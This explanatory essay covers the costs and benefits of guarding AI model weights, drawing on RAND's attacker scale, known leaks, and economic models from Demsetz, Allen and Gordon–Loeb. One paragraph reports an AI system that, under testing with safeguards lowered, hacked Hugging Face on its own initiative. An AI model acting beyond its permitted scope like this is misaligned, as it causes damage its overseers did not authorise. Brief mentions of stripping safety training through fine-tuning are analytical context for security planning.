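# Costs and Benefits of Enforcing Access Controls on AI Model Weights

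## Model weights and the means of guarding them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the trained model. The weights of a leading model are expensive to produce but cost very little to copy, so developers who want to keep them private use access controls, which are technical, physical and organisational measures that limit who can read, copy or use the file. These controls cost money, slow down research and rule out some uses of the model. Judging whether they are worth it requires economics as much as computer security.

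A developer has to decide whether to keep its model weights private or publish them for anyone to download, as Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have done. If it keeps them private, it also has to decide how hard to guard them against theft. Once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value, as the American research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

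### What is in the file

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the constants in that arithmetic. During training, the developer runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the intended ones. For a language model, the examples total trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency.

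A model's weights are stored as a large file. In 2024, RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, took up terabytes, and it expected that size to grow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That much data is hard to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on a portable drive.

Producing the file is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives the same range for compute, data and engineering combined.

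Someone who steals the file skips nearly all of that expense. RAND notes that the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. In 2024, RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the file itself. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts the "immediate, deployable capability" that a stolen weight file gives with a stolen training recipe, which is worth little to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

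Theft also leaves the original in place, so the developer can still run the model and sell access to it, and may not notice the theft. Economists call such a good non-rival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. The developer does lose exclusivity, and with it any say over what people do with the model.

No one can undo the copying either. An owner can change a stolen password, but a copied model keeps working whatever its developer does. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, which leaves no site to ask for a takedown.

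Being a discrete object makes weights easier to guard, because a company can keep them on a small number of servers. Know-how, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer can carry an architecture out of the building in memory, but two terabytes of weights are too much to memorise.

### Four kinds of access

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send inputs to the developer's servers through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests) and receive outputs. The developer can log their requests, filter the outputs, fix faults for all users at once and close accounts.

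Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer can then query the adapted version without holding its weights. Even this limited access can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to strip the safety training out of GPT-4. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites their result as proof that unpublished models are vulnerable too, but adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. Another group removed the safety training from an earlier published model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

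Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot see what they do and cannot effectively withdraw permission.

Certain employees have the weights file of an unpublished model, and a partner that runs the model on its own premises may have it too. Someone who steals the file can use it about as freely as someone who downloads a published model, but the stolen model is, on average, more capable. It may also be more dangerous than a published model of equal ability. A developer that plans to publish can filter hazardous material out of the training data and test how the model behaves after tampering, while one that plans to keep the model on its own servers may instead rely on monitoring, which does not cover a stolen copy.

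According to RAND, most uses of a model do not require free read access to its full weights, so few people need it. A customer who wants a contract summarised needs only the summary. For researchers at the developer who are testing a new fine-tuning method, engineers can build a program that runs the training and returns the results without handing over the weights. NTIA also describes intermediate arrangements, in which a developer gives vetted researchers access that it denies to the public. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

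For some users, access to a model through a hosted service is a poor substitute for having the weights. A hospital or a bank may be unable to send confidential data to an outside company, and would have to run the model itself. Groups with little money use published weights to adapt models to languages that large developers neglect, or to look for flaws that the developer missed. When a developer withholds the weights, these users' losses count toward the enforcement cost, which is everything given up to keep others out.

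### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. These range from mundane methods, such as exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords, to bribery, planting a job candidate, armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods in the real world, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give full remote control of a device.

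RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level to match each.

| Level | Example of an attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate, or a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an employee has less money but starts with access |
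| SL4 | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets cover only the operation itself, not the infrastructure that a state has built up over decades, so they understate what a defender faces at the highest security levels. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-level ones. The definition of SL5 is also worded more weakly than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them.

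Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the five classes unchanged in 2026. Companies have also used RAND's work in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises security measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models become proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The evaluation gave that developer zero for quantitative security thresholds because it had stated none.

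That gap comes partly from the scale itself. RAND defines the attackers fairly precisely but is much less certain about what would stop them. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, their views ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would hold off everybody to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also states explicitly that the levels do not imply which one a given model needs. A company can use them to work out what it would take to resist a particular attacker, but it has to decide on other grounds whether doing so is worthwhile.

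### The record of thefts and leaks

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems.

By 2024 RAND could point to at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Both models leaked through people who had permission to hold the weights, so stronger defences against hackers would have made no difference, though giving the weights to fewer people might have prevented the leaks.

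Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, a financially motivated criminal group first took account details and access credentials. Later that month, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they accessed billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, lists model weights among the data affected, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes them as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers.

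Criminals have now reached private model weights in a publicly known attack, getting in through a supplier's supplier. The precedent is modest, because none of the three accounts names a frontier developer or a finished model, and the intruders may not have been after the weights. 杨 describes the attack as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access. Greig quotes Google's investigators, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims. A thief can often use a model, or sell access to it, without stealing its weights.

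In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI system had acted on its own initiative in hacking Hugging Face, the main site for sharing published models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that the incident affected internal datasets and service credentials, so it was not a weight theft. But it shows that software can carry out the kind of intrusion that RAND's table measures by the people and months needed. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is not weight theft either. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of it in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*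 (2026).

The small number of known cases does not show that theft is rare. RAND says that most intrusions by capable, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases will therefore tend to miss the most capable attackers.

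### The question as an inequality

A protective measure is worth buying while the expected loss it prevents exceeds its enforcement cost. Expected loss is the probability of a theft multiplied by the damage the theft would do. If a measure lowers the probability over some period from p₀ to p₁, the damage is D and the enforcement cost over the same period is C, the condition is:

(p₀ − p₁) × D > C

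The break-even point comes where a further unit of protection costs exactly as much as the loss it prevents.

All four quantities are hard to estimate. There is little public evidence about p₀, for the reasons just given. p₁ depends on how well the measure works against the attackers who are likely to try, and RAND's experts disagreed about this at the upper levels. D depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead of what is freely available, and on whether the sum includes harm to people other than the owner. It also depends on the copying cost, because preventing the theft prevents less damage if the thief could have got an adequate substitute cheaply by other means. C includes slower research and abandoned uses of the model, which are harder to add up than invoices.

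A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has no theft to prevent. The benefit of withholding them is the harm this would avert, counting only harm that existing models and other technology don't already make possible. The drawback is the loss of everything people would have done with the weights.

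## The economics of when exclusion is worth its cost

Keeping people away from a good takes fences, guards or lawyers, which use up resources that could have gone elsewhere. *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* (Harold Demsetz, 1964) argues that a valuable good without a price is not necessarily a market failure, as many economists believed in the early 1960s, because pricing has costs of its own. Buyers and sellers have to strike bargains ("exchange cost"), and somebody has to keep out those who haven't paid ("police cost"). Where these costs exceed the gains from pricing, it is efficient to charge nothing and leave the good unguarded.

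### Free parking and free weights

Demsetz's first example is free parking at a shopping plaza. Some of the people who park there buy nothing, and shoppers pay for their spaces through higher prices for merchandise. On the usual view, the plaza has too many spaces because nobody is charged for using them. Charging would reduce the number of spaces needed, but it would also require barriers and attendants and take up drivers' time. If this costs more than the land it saves, shoppers may prefer to pay for some extra spaces for freeloaders. Because much depends on the price of land, Demsetz expected more free parking in the suburbs than in town centres, and he thought both free and paid parking could be efficient.

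The plaza can afford this because it recovers the cost of the car park from something else. Demsetz contrasts the plaza with an orchard whose blossom feeds a neighbour's bees. Working out and collecting a fair payment for the nectar would cost more than the nectar is worth, so the grower gets nothing for it and plants trees only if the apples alone pay for them.

Some AI developers give away model weights to sell a related service, much as a shopping plaza offers free parking to sell merchandise. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers for hosting and running them in its cloud. Weights and hosting are complements, meaning that people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models,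 all of which need computers to run on.

Chip makers are in a similar position. The Decoder, in *Nvidia steps into the open source AI gap*, calls Nvidia's open models a tool for selling more of its hardware, and the company plans to invest $26 billion in such models over five years, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, led a public call for open-weight models (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had not signed. A company that sells access to a model gives away its product if it publishes the weights. How a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

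A freeloader's car takes up a parking space that someone else could use, whereas model weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent anyone else's. In this respect, the case for a zero price is stronger for weights than for parking.

The other difference concerns rivals. Demsetz asked why a competing shop wouldn't open next door, avoid the expense of a car park and undercut the plaza. He answered that land beside a free car park would become more expensive, so the competitor would pay in rent what it saved on parking. The plaza's owner could even buy the surrounding land in advance and collect that rent. Published weights have no equivalent of that land, so if the licence allows it, any cloud company can host Qwen without having paid to train it and without paying rent to Alibaba. Nvidia is closer to the owner who bought the surrounding land, because anyone hosting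 an open model needs chips, though not necessarily Nvidia's.

Xu and colleagues model this problem formally. A developer chooses a licence fee and a degree of openness, which covers everything it discloses to help others adapt its model, including weights. A customer then builds a product on the model, and later a rival developer appears. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but it also makes it easier to switch to the rival's. If customers learn little that ties them to one model, the developer does best by being fully open, charging a high fee and accepting that they will leave. With somewhat stronger ties, it does better to restrict openness in order to keep them. With very strong ties, a low fee and more openness become profitable, because customers' accumulated experience with the model keeps them from switching. So having a complement to sell justifies free weights only if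 the developer also expects to be the one selling it.

### What exclusion buys

To explain why goods should not generally be free, Demsetz asks the reader to imagine a law that forbids both arresting car thieves and using private protection against them. Cars would be as useful as before, but nobody would pay full value for a car that a stranger could take, or when he could take a neighbour's instead. Manufacturers would see the lower bids and build too few cars. Similarly, a developer that expects rivals to take its weights will put less money into training the next model.

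His other argument is that prices provide information. If crossing a bridge is free, nobody finds out whether a second bridge would be worth building. This is a reason to charge a toll even when the bridge is uncrowded and one more car costs nothing. Running a model does cost something, but the argument still applies to the cost of training, because what customers pay is evidence of whether another training run is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. API access lets the developer collect this evidence cheaply by charging for each use.

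Cheaper enforcement does not always justify more enforcement. Demsetz pointed out that technical progress lowers the cost of building parking spaces as well as the cost of policing them, so enforcement should expand only if its cost falls faster than the cost of producing the good. A developer that can retrain an equivalent model for a tenth of the original cost has less reason to guard the old one, even if guarding it has also become somewhat cheaper.

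### When property rights appear

Three years later, in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) turned the argument into a historical thesis that people create property rights when the gains from making owners bear the effects of their actions outgrow the cost of doing so. His evidence came from anthropologists' work on the Montagnais, an Indigenous people around Quebec. Jesuit accounts from the 1630s and 1640s contain no sign of private hunting land. Each hunter left fewer animals for the rest, but while people hunted mainly for food, the effect was too small to be worth addressing. The fur trade then raised both the value of pelts and the scale of hunting. By the early eighteenth century, hunters were marking off territories by blazing trees with their crests.

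No such system developed on the southwestern plains. The animals there had less commercial value and wandered over wide tracts, whereas forest animals stay within small areas. A boundary on the plains would have cost a great deal to police and protected little. The Quebec rules could also be narrow, allowing a starving man to kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

By these criteria, a frontier model's weights are a strong candidate for private control, because they are valuable and a developer can confine them to a small number of servers. Selling API access resembles the beaver rule, since the customer consumes the output and leaves the file behind. Meta's history also fits, as it made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own applications and an API. But one company's change is weak evidence,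 and Xu and colleagues would look for the reason in competition and future business. Demsetz said that a rigorous test of the thesis would need extensive empirical work. Without separate measurements of gains and costs, it is easy to explain almost any outcome afterwards by assuming that one had come to exceed the other.

### Assets too valuable to protect

Demsetz's thesis suggests that ownership of an asset becomes more secure as the asset becomes more valuable. Allen (2002), in *The Rhino's Horn*, found an exception. Rising value also attracts thieves, and past some point the cost of keeping an asset can rise faster than its value.

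Suppose that an asset is worth v and that a thief chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also his chance of success. Effort costs him c(e), and each extra bit costs more than the last. He picks e to maximise

e × v − c(e)

and so keeps going until the last bit of effort costs exactly v. In Allen's example c(e) = e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so the thief sets e = v, and the chance of theft equals the value of the asset. Something worth 0.3 has a 30% chance of being stolen.

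The owner knows this and keeps the asset with probability 1 − v. If he can choose how valuable to make it, he maximises

(1 − v) × v

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2v, which is zero at v = 1/2. The best asset to own is therefore worth 1/2, which leaves the owner with 1/4 on average. An asset worth 0.9 would leave him with 0.09 on average, and one worth 1 would leave him with nothing, because the thief would be certain to succeed. Here, 1 is the value at which all-out effort becomes worthwhile for the thief, and its equivalent in dollars falls as theft gets cheaper.

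A valuable asset goes unguarded only if four further conditions hold, which Allen takes from the legal scholar Henry Smith. At high values the thief must care more about the asset than the owner does, the two must be unable to trade, protection by a third party must be uneconomical, and the asset must not divide into smaller pieces worth guarding. Allen's example is a famous diamond. The owner wants it whole, but a thief can cut it into untraceable stones, so the thief may spend more to get it than the owner will spend to keep it.

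Weights plausibly meet the first two conditions. A thief can put a model to uses that its developer forgoes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reputational, legal and commercial pressures give companies a reason to deploy models safely, and a thief escapes those pressures. A developer is also unlikely to sell its weights to a criminal gang or a hostile intelligence service at any price. The case for the other two conditions looks weaker. Governments can help with protection, and hosted access already lets people use a model without possessing the file. Allen expected valuable assets to go unprotected only rarely, because owners usually find a way to avoid this.

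His algebra also assumes that theft takes the asset away, whereas a developer whose weights have been copied still has them. If a theft destroys only half of the asset's value to its owner, the owner maximises (1 − v/2) × v. This keeps rising until v = 1, so the owner has no reason to make the asset less valuable. A developer that expects to keep most of its customers after a theft is in this position, and its calculation leaves out harm to outsiders.

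### Cheaper policing, or a less tempting prize

Allen describes two ways to rescue an asset that has become too costly to protect. One is to make policing cheaper. Barbed wire did this in the arid American West by letting ranchers enclose open range. For weights, the equivalents would be confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during processing, and egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a server or data centre in a given time. Egress limits suit weights particularly well because the file is much larger than the answers customers receive. But Allen warns that innovation takes time and may not work. The film industry encrypted DVDs, and people broke the encryption fairly quickly.

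The other remedy is to deliberately make the asset less valuable. Poaching helped reduce Africa's black rhinos from at least 65,000 in 1970 to fewer than 4,000 about three decades later. Rangers in Namibia and Zimbabwe responded by drugging the animals and sawing off their horns every 18 to 24 months. A rhino without a horn is worth less in total, but poachers wanted only the horn, while the state valued tourism and biodiversity. Zimbabwe was losing at least one rhino every five days in 1992, and a 1996 account that Allen cites reports none poached since early 1994. He adds that conservation biologists still disagreed about how much of the improvement came from dehorning.

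Sterile seed follows the same logic. In 1998 a cotton seed company and the US Department of Agriculture announced a patent on a gene that stops a crop's seeds from germinating. The gene makes little difference to a farmer who buys new seed each year, but it makes stolen seed nearly worthless to a pirate who wants to breed from it. (Monsanto, which later acquired the patent, said after public protest that it would not use the gene commercially.) Allen gives a similar explanation for frequent software upgrades, which make pirated copies of old versions less attractive.

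A developer could try each of these with weights. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data is a form of dehorning, because it removes something that a weapons maker wants and most customers would not miss. Weights that ran only on hardware holding a secret key would be like sterile seed. Releasing new models quickly makes a stolen file go out of date sooner. A developer can also give a partner's data centre a smaller model and keep the best one in its own data centres.

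Removing what a thief wants works only when the thief and the owner want different things. Allen notes that cutting off elephants' tusks has been less successful than dehorning rhinos, because a tusk is a tooth full of nerves and removing it damages the rest of the animal. A model's skill at finding software flaws seems more like a tusk than a horn. Criminals want it to break into systems, but paying customers want much the same skill to repair them, so a developer that removed it would lose a large part of what it sells.

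### How much to spend

Neither Demsetz nor Allen offers a budget. For that, security economists usually start from a model by two accounting scholars at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect over a single period. Here v means vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and no longer value as in Allen's example. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks at all. The firm spends z, which lowers the breach probability from v to S(z, v), and it chooses z to maximise

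(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

This is the inequality from the previous section, except that the firm now chooses how much to spend. If an attack is certain, v is p₀, S is p₁, L is the damage D, and z is the enforcement cost C. The firm increases z until the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. In the simplest case that Gordon and Loeb study,

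S = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how productive the spending is. One more dollar then prevents a loss of vαL/(αz + 1)². Setting that equal to 1 and solving for z gives

z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

Suppose a developer would lose $1,000 million (L) if its weights were stolen, and an attack is certain and has a 20% chance (v) of succeeding. If α is 0.05 per million dollars, the first $20 million of security spending halves the risk, the next halving takes another $40 million, and the one after that another $80 million. Then vαL is 10, its square root is about 3.16, and the best budget is about $43 million. This budget cuts the probability of theft from 20% to 6.3% and the expected loss from $200 million to about $63 million. Spending more would reduce the expected loss further, but by less than a dollar for each extra dollar spent.

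The developer should spend nothing if the expected loss, vL, is small enough. The first dollar spent prevents vαL dollars of loss, so it isn't worth spending when vαL is below 1. With α at 0.05, that means an expected loss below $20 million. The table keeps v and α fixed and varies only the damage (all amounts in millions of dollars).

| Damage from a theft (L) | Expected loss with no spending (vL) | Best budget (z*) | Expected loss that remains | Budget as share of vL |
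|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 400 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 43 | 63 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 180 | 200 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 612 | 632 | 3% |

Because of the square root, damage a hundred times larger justifies a budget only about fourteen times larger. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models firms deploying AI, derives the same square-root rule and the same region of zero spending. The values of v and α here are illustrative. A developer would have to estimate them from its own defences, and Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities.

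### Breaches not worth resisting

Gordon and Loeb also examine a second kind of function, S = v^(αz + 1), which leads to different advice for badly exposed information. With the same α, the first $20 million squares the breach probability. If v is 0.5, the probability falls to 0.25, which saves $250 million of expected loss on a $1,000 million asset, but if v is 0.99, it falls only to about 0.98, which saves less than $10 million. For these values of α and L, no spending is worthwhile once v passes roughly 98%. Their example is a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

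Under the first function, by contrast, a higher v never reduces the optimal spending. The choice of function therefore determines whether a developer facing a nearly unstoppable attacker should spend heavily on stopping him or defend only against weaker ones. RAND's experts disagreed on this point for the most capable states. Even someone who thinks those states are unstoppable can accept the case for defences against criminals, since v and α differ between attackers.

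### The 37% ceiling

The model's most famous result is that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without it, which Gordon and Loeb prove for both kinds of function. For the function in the worked example, the limit is 25%, and the budget reaches it when the expected loss is $80 million. Mathematicians later extended the 37% limit to every log-convex breach function, which roughly means that each further dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before.

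Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every function that met their conditions. It doesn't. Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, gave the first counterexamples, using functions in which spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. In the same year Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found one that stays within the original conditions. He starts from a threat that a finite sum b would remove completely:

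S = v × (1 − z/b)^k, for z below b

The best budget here can come arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. Without a technical requirement about the smoothness of the curve, it can also approach 100%. This makes sense when k is close to 1, because each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk until the threat is gone. If complete safety costs slightly less than the expected loss, buying nearly all of it is worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb later acknowledged in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, written with Lei Zhou, that the rule does not always hold.

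The percentage has nevertheless become a rule of thumb. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to budgets for controlling AI agents and concludes that any programme costing more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". This is doubtful for weights. An attacker needs only one way in, and RAND lists 38 kinds. Closing the first few may achieve little, and the benefit comes only when most are closed. Hausken's curve describes this pattern, and the ceiling doesn't apply to it. As Gordon and Loeb point out, large fixed costs also raise the justified share, unless they are so large that the whole project is no longer worthwhile. A separate building for the servers that hold the weights is one such fixed cost.

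### Where weights do not fit the model

Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm can put a fixed figure on its loss, and they exclude national assets and catastrophes from their model. The damage from stolen weights is much less certain. It shrinks as competitors catch up, and it could be very large if the thief uses the AI model as a weapon. The square root in the first formula reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. A developer that puts the damage at $1,000 million when it is really $10,000 million will spend $43 million instead of $180 million. It underspends by a factor of about four, which is serious but smaller than the tenfold error in its estimate.

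A worse problem is that their attacker does not react, so the probability of an attack is the same whatever the defences or the prize. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) model an attacker who looks at the defences and then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs him c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. He gives up once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when G is much larger than c. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of getting s that low the price of deterrence.

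In one of their illustrations, the defender's potential loss and the attacker's prize are both 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and an attempt initially has a 75% chance of success. The Gordon–Loeb formula (with α = 1) recommends spending about 1.7, which lowers that chance to 27%. But this attacker then tries between three and four times and gets in with a probability of 69%, so the defender expects to lose 8.6, including the money spent. If the defender instead spends 6.9, enough to deter the attacker, he loses nothing more. The best budget is thus 69% of the potential loss. Depending on the numbers, their defender may do best by spending enough to deter the attack, a middling amount or nothing, and a small change in the starting vulnerability can change which of these is best.

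Making the theft of model weights unprofitable is a demanding standard. If a state valued a model at $500 million and each attempt to steal it cost $10 million, RAND's upper figure for an SL4 operation, the developer would have to keep the chance of success below about 2% per attempt to deter it. A government that wants the model for military reasons may try even at lower odds, because it may not weigh costs against gains as a business would.

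The firm in the Gordon–Loeb model also owns the information alone, pays for all the protection and bears the whole loss. A frontier developer may share its weights with cloud providers or other partners, and its security budget does little to protect their copies. If two companies each hold the weights and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. Part of the damage may fall on people who have no say in these security budgets.

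Finally, the model treats a gamble as equal to its average outcome. This is reasonable for a bank that suffers many small frauds a year, because the losses even out. But a developer with one frontier model loses either $1,000 million or nothing, and Gordon and Loeb accept that a risk-averse firm should spend more than their formula recommends. Their model also covers only a single period, so it doesn't show how risk accumulates. A 6.3% chance of theft per year, the optimum in the worked example, comes to about 18% over three years if nothing else changes.

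*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the single period of the original Gordon-Loeb model with attacks that arrive in bursts over time. That suits a firm that can recover from repeated thefts, but with model weights, most of the damage may come from the first successful theft. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) let the defender of an AI system divide its money between finding weaknesses before an attack and making repairs afterwards. They find that faster repair can be worth buying because it shortens the time an intruder has. Repairs can help prevent later thefts, but they cannot recover weights that have already been stolen.

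## What a thief gains from stolen weights, and how long the gain lasts

The owner of stolen weights still has them, so the thief's gain can be much larger or smaller than the owner's loss. A developer deciding how much to spend on protection needs to estimate both. Its own loss is part of the damage in the break-even calculation, and the thief's gain determines how many attempts he is willing to make.

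| Part | What the thief gains | What the owner loses | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost avoided | The price of an equivalent model | Nothing, because it has already spent the money | Cheaper training |
| Sales | Profit from selling access | Profit from customers who leave | Newer models |
| Technological lead | The time he would have needed to catch up | Its advantage over that rival | The rival's own progress |
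| Safeguards removed | Uses that the developer forbids | Reputation, perhaps; outsiders suffer most of the harm | Better defences, or an equally capable published model |

### What a theft saves

A developer's past spending is a poor measure of the thief's gain. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data. A competitor who learns what works from the leading models can skip much of that exploration, so building an equivalent model may cost far less than the original did.

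The loss of sales is also easy to overstate, because a thief would still have to pay to run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in a chip's memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the owner's advantage. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on computing to run its models (inference), or 60 cents for each dollar of its $4.5 billion in revenue. A thief with the same running costs could still undercut Anthropic, because he wouldn't have to recover the $4.1 billion it spent on computing for research. He would also need customers willing to buy from him, and a foreign company that altered and renamed the model would find them more easily.

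The thief's gain can be written as a formula. Let U be what using the model is worth to him, R the cost of running it, and T what he would have to pay for an equivalent if he didn't steal one. With the stolen model he gets U − R. Without it he gets U − R − T, or nothing if that is negative. As long as U exceeds R, his gain is the smaller of two amounts:

gain = min(U − R, T)

Suppose an equivalent model would cost $500 million to train. A criminal gang that could make $30 million from the model, at a running cost of $5 million, would not train one itself, so it gains $25 million from the theft. A large company that expects to make $10 billion from the model, at a running cost of $3 billion, would have trained its own, so it gains the $500 million it saves.

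### Does expensive inference make theft less attractive?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stealing weights could become less worthwhile. Models such as OpenAI's o1 reason at length before they answer, and do better with more compute for this reasoning. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in compute at this stage often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. He then imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times as much compute to run their models. A theft would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says falls about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and at anything like the scale of today's leading models, that would cost far more than the theft had saved.

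Cheaper training mainly reduces the large company's gain, which falls from $500 million to $125 million after one year and about $31 million after two. The gang still gains its $25 million after two years, but by the third year the training cost, T, is about $8 million, which limits the gang's gain too. Higher running costs mainly hurt the gang, whose gain falls to $5 million if those costs rise from $5 million to $25 million. The theft still saves the company $500 million, because it would have had to pay the same running costs for its own model.

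Training has not levelled off the way it does in Ord's scenario. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A given model becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, but each new generation takes more computing power than the last. Running costs also had not overtaken development costs at the companies for which Epoch AI has figures. In 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing for research than for inference, as did two Chinese developers, MiniMax ($142 million against $38 million in the first nine months) and Z.ai ($183 million against $9 million in the first half).

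Total spending has since risen sharply. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (*The finances of AI*) and that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year. These totals don't separate research from inference, but *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies still use more computing power to develop new models than to serve existing ones commercially.

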